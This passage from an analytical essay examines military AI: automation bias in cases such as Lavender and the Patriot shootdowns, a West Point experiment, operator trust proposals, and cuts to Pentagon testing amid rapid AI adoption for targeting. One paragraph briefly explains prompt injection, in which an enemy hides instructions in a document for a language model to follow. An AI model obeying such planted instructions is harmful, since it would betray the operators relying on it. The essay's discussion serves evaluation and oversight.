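This estimate covers people flagged in error and does not show how many of them the army attacked. If the sample contained 300 people, the true error rate could plausibly have been from about 6.6 to 13.4 per cent, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people wrongly flagged. The rate may also have shifted when officers changed the score at which Lavender flagged someone. One officer said that a broader definition of a Hamas operative brought in police and civil defence workers.

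Kane and Chaudhry write that reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each decision. In Abraham's article, that figure comes from one source, who used the time mainly to confirm that the target was male. That check would not reveal when Lavender had flagged the wrong man.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) disputed this account in a statement to the Guardian, denying that it uses AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must independently verify each target. Fortune (2024) could not verify Abraham's sources. Kahn and colleagues cite later Washington Post reporting in a footnote and judge that the early claim that decisions took only seconds was probably wrong.

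Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two accounts partly compatible. Both describe software that gathers information about individuals, but they differ on how much checking analysts did afterwards. A rule requiring independent checks does not prove that analysts under pressure carried them out, and one officer's 20 seconds of checking does not show how much the others did.

Even if Abraham's sources are right, Lavender is a doubtful example of automation bias. The officers knew about the errors, and their superiors had told them to treat the output much like an order. Accepting a known error rate is a policy decision, and teaching junior officers to be sceptical would not change it. Summers (2026) addresses policy decisions more directly in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, arguing that allied governments should agree which judgements must remain human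 before they fully integrate such systems.

### An experiment with West Point cadets

Kahn and colleagues describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, looked at ten pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to tell from the shape of the wings and tail whether each was friendly or enemy. After most answers, they received advice presented as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their minds. The researchers varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing. They compared the cadets' results with those of 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under, from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

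In the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the public. The researchers estimated that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

The cadets also responded to the right information, which was how well the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when told that the adviser was well tested and in 4.6 per cent when told that it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference to them. Among the public, the description of the testing had virtually no effect.

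Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice at similar rates, 44.4 per cent for cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public. It is hard to tell how much disuse these figures show. The cadets' figure represents 229 rejections in 516 rounds, which is about the number of easier rounds in which they received any AI advice, correct or not. Roughly half of that advice should have been correct, so if all 229 were rejections of correct advice, cadets turned down nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. More likely, the count includes rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The researchers say they cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer.

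The experiment weakens any claim that military users will inevitably defer to a machine. But the paper acknowledges that it does not show that training made the difference, and the two groups took part three years apart. The experiment also did not test errors of omission. A 12-minute survey cannot reproduce the conditions that worried the Army's air defence commander after the Patriot shootdowns, quoted by Hawley as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Complacency may take weeks of good results to develop, and the cadets saw only ten pictures.

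### Plummer's case for letting operators decide

Plummer, who worries more about disuse, argued in November 2025 that the Pentagon keeps buying equipment that passes its tests but then goes unused, and that the same will happen to AI unless operators define "trustworthy".

The essay compares three definitions. Engineers would stress technical assurance, such as laboratory verification and resistance to data poisoning, which Plummer expects to produce secure but brittle systems. Lawyers and political appointees would want explanations and human approval, which Plummer thinks do more to establish blame than to win wars. Operators would ask whether they could rely on the system in combat. Plummer wants the operators' definition to come first, with the other two supporting it.

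To make this measurable, Plummer proposes four questions:

- Does the system work when communications are poor or interrupted?
- Does it reduce the operator's mental workload?
- Can a unit connect it to other command-post systems without an engineering degree?
- When it fails, does it fail gracefully or catastrophically?

Congress would formally require an operator trust assessment before an AI system enters production or operational use, and operators would give their views early and repeatedly. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer would settle disputes between the three definitions and could hold back systems that operators lacked confidence in.

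Ding's history supports the case for consulting users early. Kane and Chaudhry also expect operators to bypass systems they do not trust, and Schmidt and Guertin similarly argue that less testing slows adoption. But operators can also trust a system too much. Patriot crews would probably have passed a trust assessment in 2002, since their training had taught them to trust the software and its record against Scuds had impressed the Army. A language model poses a similar danger, because it can present a fabricated target in fluent prose with precise coordinates.

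Plummer partly anticipates this by saying that the assessment should be weighed against other criteria, including operational testing. Two of the four questions also concern performance, which testers can measure. But none of the four covers how often the system is wrong or whether operators notice when it is.

A better assessment would measure what operators do as well as how they feel. Testers could give operators a mixture of right and wrong outputs, as Kahn and colleagues did, and count how many of each they accept. Operators who accepted everything or rejected everything would fail. Kane and Chaudhry propose similar experiments to measure how carefully operators check a system's output at the speed of real operations.

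### Judging a surprise in flight

Even an expert may not know at once whether an autonomous aircraft has made a mistake. In *A Rulebook for Surprises*, Search (2026) draws on experience as the first Air Force pilot to operate the YFQ-42A, an uncrewed aircraft meant to fly alongside fighters. Test pilots usually treat unexpected behaviour as a malfunction, but this aircraft's software can find solutions its operator has not thought of, so a surprising manoeuvre may be a good one. Search argues that operators who reject everything they do not understand will turn an expensive autonomous aircraft into "just another drone".

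Search wants the Air Force to write a manual for supervising such software on any aircraft. The manual would grade tasks by how hard they are for the software, which may be quite different from how hard they are for a person. For example, software trained to support ground troops within a rectangular area might adapt more easily to a strike mission than to supporting troops in an area of another shape. Simulators would estimate the software's reliability on each task, and the manual would express the risk as a probability. The grading would also account for how busy the operator is, since a pilot racing to intercept an enemy fighter may have time for only one command every five minutes.

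This is a practical form of trust calibration because operators learn when to rely on the machine, instead of being asked whether they trust it in general. Search also recognises that simulator results are useful only if the simulated conditions and sensor data resemble those in combat. But the essay gives no figures for how often the aircraft surprised its operators or how often the surprises were good. Its one example from a live flight is a bad surprise. The software only had to hold its altitude and speed and stay inside an area on the map, but it made an inappropriate turn, so Search took over and put the aircraft on a planned heading. Search had an expert on call and could concentrate on one aircraft, and a pilot in combat may have neither advantage.

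## Whether the Pentagon can test AI before fielding it

A manual like the one Search wants would need reliability figures, and testers would have to measure them again whenever the software changed. Schmidt and Guertin argued in September 2025 that the Pentagon was dismissing the people who do this work just as the work was increasing. The Navy can now update a warship's combat software mid-deployment, and new purchasing methods aim to deliver systems in months instead of years. The older approach, one large trial followed by months of fixes, is too slow for this pace.

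Connected systems also give testers more to check. Schmidt and Guertin imagine a mission collapsing because one drone cannot connect through one network under one condition that nobody tested. To use invented numbers, ten types of drone, ten networks and ten kinds of jamming make 1,000 combinations, and updating one type of drone would require retesting 100 of them.

Schmidt and Guertin favour automating much of this work but do not think the tools can replace people yet. Car companies test software in simulators, but a car works with far fewer outside systems than a joint force does, and few military projects have managed a realistic operational test this way. In a longer paper with John Robert, *The Pentagon’s Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* (2026), they add that a simulation that does not match reality will produce over-optimistic results. Testers therefore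 have to check the simulator as well as the weapon.

Schmidt and Guertin also claim that cutting tests slows adoption, because commanders hesitate to rely on a system whose limits they do not know. They give no example, and the record is mixed. The Army relied on the Patriot's automatic mode despite faults that its testers had found. In the 2026 air campaign, according to Kane and Chaudhry, Central Command used Claude through Maven to produce roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, although the Pentagon had no adequate way to evaluate such models. Schmidt and Guertin are more convincing when they say that users without test results may trust a system too little or too much.

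### What the May 2025 order cut

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's order of 27 May 2025, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, cut the office to 30 civilian posts, including at most one senior executive, and 15 military posts. Contractors had to leave within seven days. Hegseth wrote that the office performed redundant work that the law did not require, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year. The order gives no percentages or starting total, so others have calculated the size of the cut in different ways.

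A defence official told DefenseScoop that the office had 94 people before the cuts, 82 of them civilians. These figures are probably the basis for Kane and Chaudhry's statement that Hegseth cut the staff roughly in half. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126 civilian posts, of which 106 were filled. It took its figures from an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress. But the posts listed in the appendix to that audit, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), add up to only 89. The order also sent back civilians who worked at the office but were employed by the armed services, and some counts may include them.

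Schmidt and Guertin's 80 per cent figure refers to resources. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* put spending at about $388.8 million in fiscal 2025, and the promised saving is 77 per cent of that. Much of the money paid for contractors, who do not appear in the staff totals.

| What is counted | Before | After | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
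| All staff, civilian and military | 94 | 45 | 52% |
| Civilian posts in GAO's appendix | 89 | 30 | 66% |
| Filled civilian posts, as reported in the press | 106 | 30 | 72% |
| All civilian posts, as reported in the press | 126 | 30 | 76% |
| Annual spending | $389 million | $89 million | 77% |

The office has since regained some posts. GAO lists 45 civilian posts in January 2026, equal to the order's total for civilians and military staff combined. The job cuts took longer than the seven days Kane and Chaudhry mention. According to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), the office issued six dismissal notices between June and October 2025.

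GAO, which had less at stake than the two former directors, largely supports them. Remaining staff took on more programmes than they could handle, some in fields they did not know, and lost access to test data for about two months when a support contract stopped. The office went from overseeing 265 programmes to 173 in a year, though some of those dropped had finished testing and the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others. The office was watching only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on the "middle tier" route, which lets the services develop and field prototypes quickly.

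GAO did not identify any faulty weapon that reached troops because of the cuts, and its warning about that risk relies heavily on interviews with the testing office's own staff. Outsiders may now find such a case harder to spot. In a letter released by Senator Warren's office (2026), members of Congress complained that the testing office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July. They also pointed out that Congress had since required the secretary to request enough money for the testing office to do its job.

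### The case for speed

In a November 2025 speech quoted by Military Times, Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." A unit that waits three years for a thoroughly tested drone has to fight without it in the meantime, when an imperfect drone might have saved lives. This is a serious argument, and a test office that counts only the failures it prevents will tend to undervalue it.

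Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 applies the same reasoning to software. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, summarises it as a call for an "AI first" force on a wartime footing, with new deadlines and with measures of how much each tool helps a mission. President Trump sent a memorandum to the national security agencies in June. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes orders to bring in the most advanced models quickly and from several vendors. Kane and Chaudhry accept part of this case and write that the barriers the Pentagon removed were "long overdue for removal".

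Jensen and Tadross (2023) tried a language model called Hermes with military planners at the Marine Corps' School of Advanced Warfighting, as they describe in *How Large-Language Models Can Revolutionize Military Planning*. Volunteers from Scale AI, a defence contractor, loaded Hermes with military doctrine, public intelligence and academic work on deterrence. They taught students how to question it and recorded what the students asked. Hermes was good at explaining an adversary's doctrine, while language models in general struggled with distances and counting.

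Nobody scored the plans or compared them with plans made without Hermes, so the trial cannot show that the model improved them. Tadross worked for Scale AI and Jensen taught at the school. They called the trial a pilot and insisted that people had to check for false answers. They also said military culture and bureaucracy were the most likely barriers to AI. Three years later the Pentagon has overcome much of that resistance, at least among its leaders, and the shortage of testers has become a larger part of the problem.

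Richards and Arrington (2026) report in *The Machine Staff* that, in a 2025 experiment at Nellis Air Force Base, an AI system drew up courses of action in less than a minute, and evaluators rated 97 per cent of its solutions viable and tactically valid. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their solutions met that standard. A plan was viable if it could work within limits such as fuel and the mix of forces.

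Richards and Arrington caution that the vendor had cleaned and translated the data before the software received it, and that the trial lasted only two weeks. The data preparation matters a great deal because the one-minute figure leaves it out, and a headquarters under attack may have no vendor to do it. A viable plan can also be a poor one if the enemy expects it. One operator called the output an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish.

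Their own recommendation is fairly cautious, because spare people help a headquarters survive when it loses its network or a section chief. They want the Pentagon to test smaller staffs at one headquarters.

### Thirty days to adopt a model

Kane and Chaudhry write that the January strategy requires the Pentagon to adopt frontier models, the most capable commercial ones, within 30 days of release. A new Barrier Removal Board can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements that Congress has not written into law. The board cannot waive the operational tests that the law requires for major weapons, but a commercial language model may never count as a major weapon.

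Thirty days could be enough for some tests. Suppose testers expect a recognition model to be right about 84 per cent of the time and want to measure its accuracy to within three percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence. The number of randomly chosen pictures they need is roughly:

n = 1.96² × 0.84 × 0.16 / 0.03² ≈ 574

A computer can label 574 pictures in minutes, but preparing the test is slow because people have to collect the pictures, agree on what each one shows, and repeat the process for snow, smoke and darkness. If they finish this before a new model arrives, a month may be plenty of time to test it. Trials with operators take longer, and language models need a separate test for each use.

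Kane and Chaudhry argue that the Pentagon is not ready in this sense, and they list five shortfalls. The first is workforce. The Pentagon has too few machine learning engineers, and a new one waits most of a year for a security clearance. It also lacks operators trained to notice when a fluent model makes things up, which *HalluLens* found to be common on some tasks.

The second shortfall is compute, the processing power that models run on. Accrediting a Pentagon computing facility takes six to 18 months, and a classified one can take more than two years. The third is data, because contracts often don't give the Pentagon the right to train AI on data from its own operations. The fourth is evaluation, because the Pentagon relies on benchmarks supplied by the vendors, who have an obvious interest in the results. The last is authority to operate, the security approval for government networks,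 which can take 12 to 18 months. In a mid-2026 survey of Pentagon decision-makers, none reported getting it in under six months.

Trump's June memorandum addressed some of this. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's alert, lists the memorandum's four themes as adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Trump also ordered standard testing methods, a plan for computing power and a reserve corps of outside experts. Kane and Chaudhry complain that he made no office responsible for assurance and directed no money to it.

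Kane and Chaudhry also object to a clause on ending contracts with companies that limit how the military may use their models. The clause followed Anthropic's refusal to allow Claude to be used for fully autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. Crowell & Moring describe it a little more narrowly, as covering companies with a "pattern of conduct" at odds with government policy. Kane and Chaudhry do not think private companies should set such limits, but they fear the Pentagon will now favour the least restrictive vendors without being able to check what any of them deliver.

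### Why security approval can be faster and evaluation cannot

Kane and Chaudhry want to speed up authority to operate, which checks whether a system endangers the network it runs on. They want to protect capability evaluation, which tests whether the system does what its vendor claims, under what conditions, and how it fails. A model could be secure and still mistake buses for missile launchers.

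Security reviewers examine one fixed version of a system. If a developer releases a new model every three months and the review takes 12 to 18 months, the version they approve will be four to six releases old. Kane and Chaudhry would give fast-changing models provisional approval and monitor them continuously. This is reasonable for security, since an intrusion may leave traces on the network and administrators can disconnect the system. But network monitoring won't reveal wrong answers, so someone has to measure the model's error rate before a unit depends on it.

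The two checks overlap more than the essay suggests. In a prompt injection attack, an enemy hides instructions in a document so that a language model processing it will follow them. The attack exploits a security weakness and can also make the model fail at its task, so the two groups of reviewers would have to share results.

Kane and Chaudhry also say that their proposals would not slow the Pentagon's priority projects, which is hard to reconcile with a check that "cannot be relaxed". If evaluation takes 60 days, the Pentagon must either miss the 30-day deadline or relax the check. Their remark that an unproven model "has no business in a targeting cell" suggests that the Pentagon could release a new model for office work within 30 days and keep it out of targeting until it passes the evaluation.

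### Maven's 60 per cent

According to Kane and Chaudhry, the latest public accuracy figures for Maven date from 2024. In evaluations by the 18th Airborne Corps, an Army command, Maven identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, so its error rate was two and a half times theirs.

The comparison measures how often the label matched the object. It leaves out speed, the main reason for using the software, and a single percentage does not separate missed tanks from tanks reported where there were none. The result also does not mean that 40 per cent of strikes would hit the wrong thing, because people are supposed to check a target before an attack.

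A commander most needs to know how well analysts do with Maven's help. If the software's mistakes and the analysts' mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong about only six objects in 100 (0.40 × 0.16 = 0.064). A team that settled every disagreement correctly would then be wrong about only those six, far fewer than either alone, while analysts who always deferred to Maven would be wrong about 40. The two published percentages are not enough to determine where a real team falls in that range.

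The percentages are an even weaker guide to performance in 2026. Developers may have retrained the recognition models several times since the evaluation, and the targets and terrain of the Iran campaign may differ from those tested. The percentages also don't cover the language model that now ranks targets.

Kane and Chaudhry write that nobody outside the programme can say whether the gap has closed, widened or reversed. They later say that nobody inside it knows how many identifications in the 2026 campaign were correct. Outsiders can't easily know whether this second claim is true, since the programme may keep classified results. The first claim is worrying enough, because the public has no current figure for a system that officials hope will support 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If a proper check of each decision took ten minutes, checking them all would require about 167 analysts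 working at once.

### The proposed remedies and what exists

Kane and Chaudhry want Congress to pay for independent test centres at universities and federally funded research centres. The test centres would compare models with human analysts on classified data, try to deceive the models, repeat the tests for each new version and run experiments with operators. Their tests would end the reliance on vendors' own figures. But the centres would depend on the Pentagon for data, and Kane and Chaudhry admit that the testing methods "barely exist".

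Congress has ordered a university institute for defence AI, but for research and training rather than testing. The nearest civilian equivalent to a military testing service comes from NIST, the government's standards institute. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported in July that the service would use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. A good general grade would still be little evidence that a model can rank targets well.

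Schmidt and Guertin put more weight on continuous testing, in which engineers test each change as they make it and front-line units try small updates alongside proven systems. A December 2025 GAO report likewise recommended involving testers early and testing in repeated rounds. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of the report's 13 recommendations but had acted on none by August 2026, according to the letter from members of Congress.

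This approach suits software that keeps changing, but it brings testers closer to the developers. In their 2026 paper, Schmidt and Guertin suggest that results from developmental testing could count towards operational findings. That would avoid repeating trials, but the results would need an independent check, or procurement officials could regain the influence that Congress tried to remove in 1983. Schmidt and Guertin also say that trials with front-line units must be reversible, though this is possible only for changes such as software updates and not for a mistaken strike.

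The two approaches would work best together, with independent centres setting the tests and engineers running them on every update. Plummer's proposals for red-team certification and operator trust assessments would need many of the same scarce people.

The evaluation team and sandboxes that Congress authorised for 2026 are more modest. The team must write department-wide standards for the performance, testing and security of AI models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. A separate task force must set up the sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments where staff can try out AI safely. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer leads the team and is also responsible for getting AI adopted, so the team would lack the operational test office's independence.

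The schedule is slow too. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* gives June 2027 as the deadline for the standards, and AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) gives 2028 for assessing major systems. By then developers will have replaced today's models several times. Kane and Chaudhry found in August that neither the team nor the sandbox existed, and neither appears to have been publicly announced by early December.

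*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill that would create reporting requirements for large AI contractors, along with voluntary guidance. The House Armed Services Committee has drafted a programme for reporting AI incidents and a framework for deploying models rapidly.

For now, much of the work falls to the Responsible AI Division, a small unit under the chief digital and AI officer. GAO's October report says the division's task was to build trust through rigorous testing and monitoring while removing policy barriers. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports GAO's finding that the division had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. Two months later, 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI were unfinished. The council that should coordinate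 them did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025.

GAO also asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. Seven said someone would monitor the system's output continuously after deployment, and three did not know, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Ten projects cannot represent the 378 the Pentagon had counted by February, a total officials thought was too low.

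Kane and Chaudhry want to put someone from this division in charge of closing the shortfalls in workforce, compute, data and evaluation. That person would have budget authority and two years to redirect existing funds to those needs. If that failed, the secretary would ask Congress for dedicated funding. The Pentagon has agreed with GAO that it should address the division's staffing needs, but officials told GAO that the division was unlikely to fill its vacancies while they were restructuring it.
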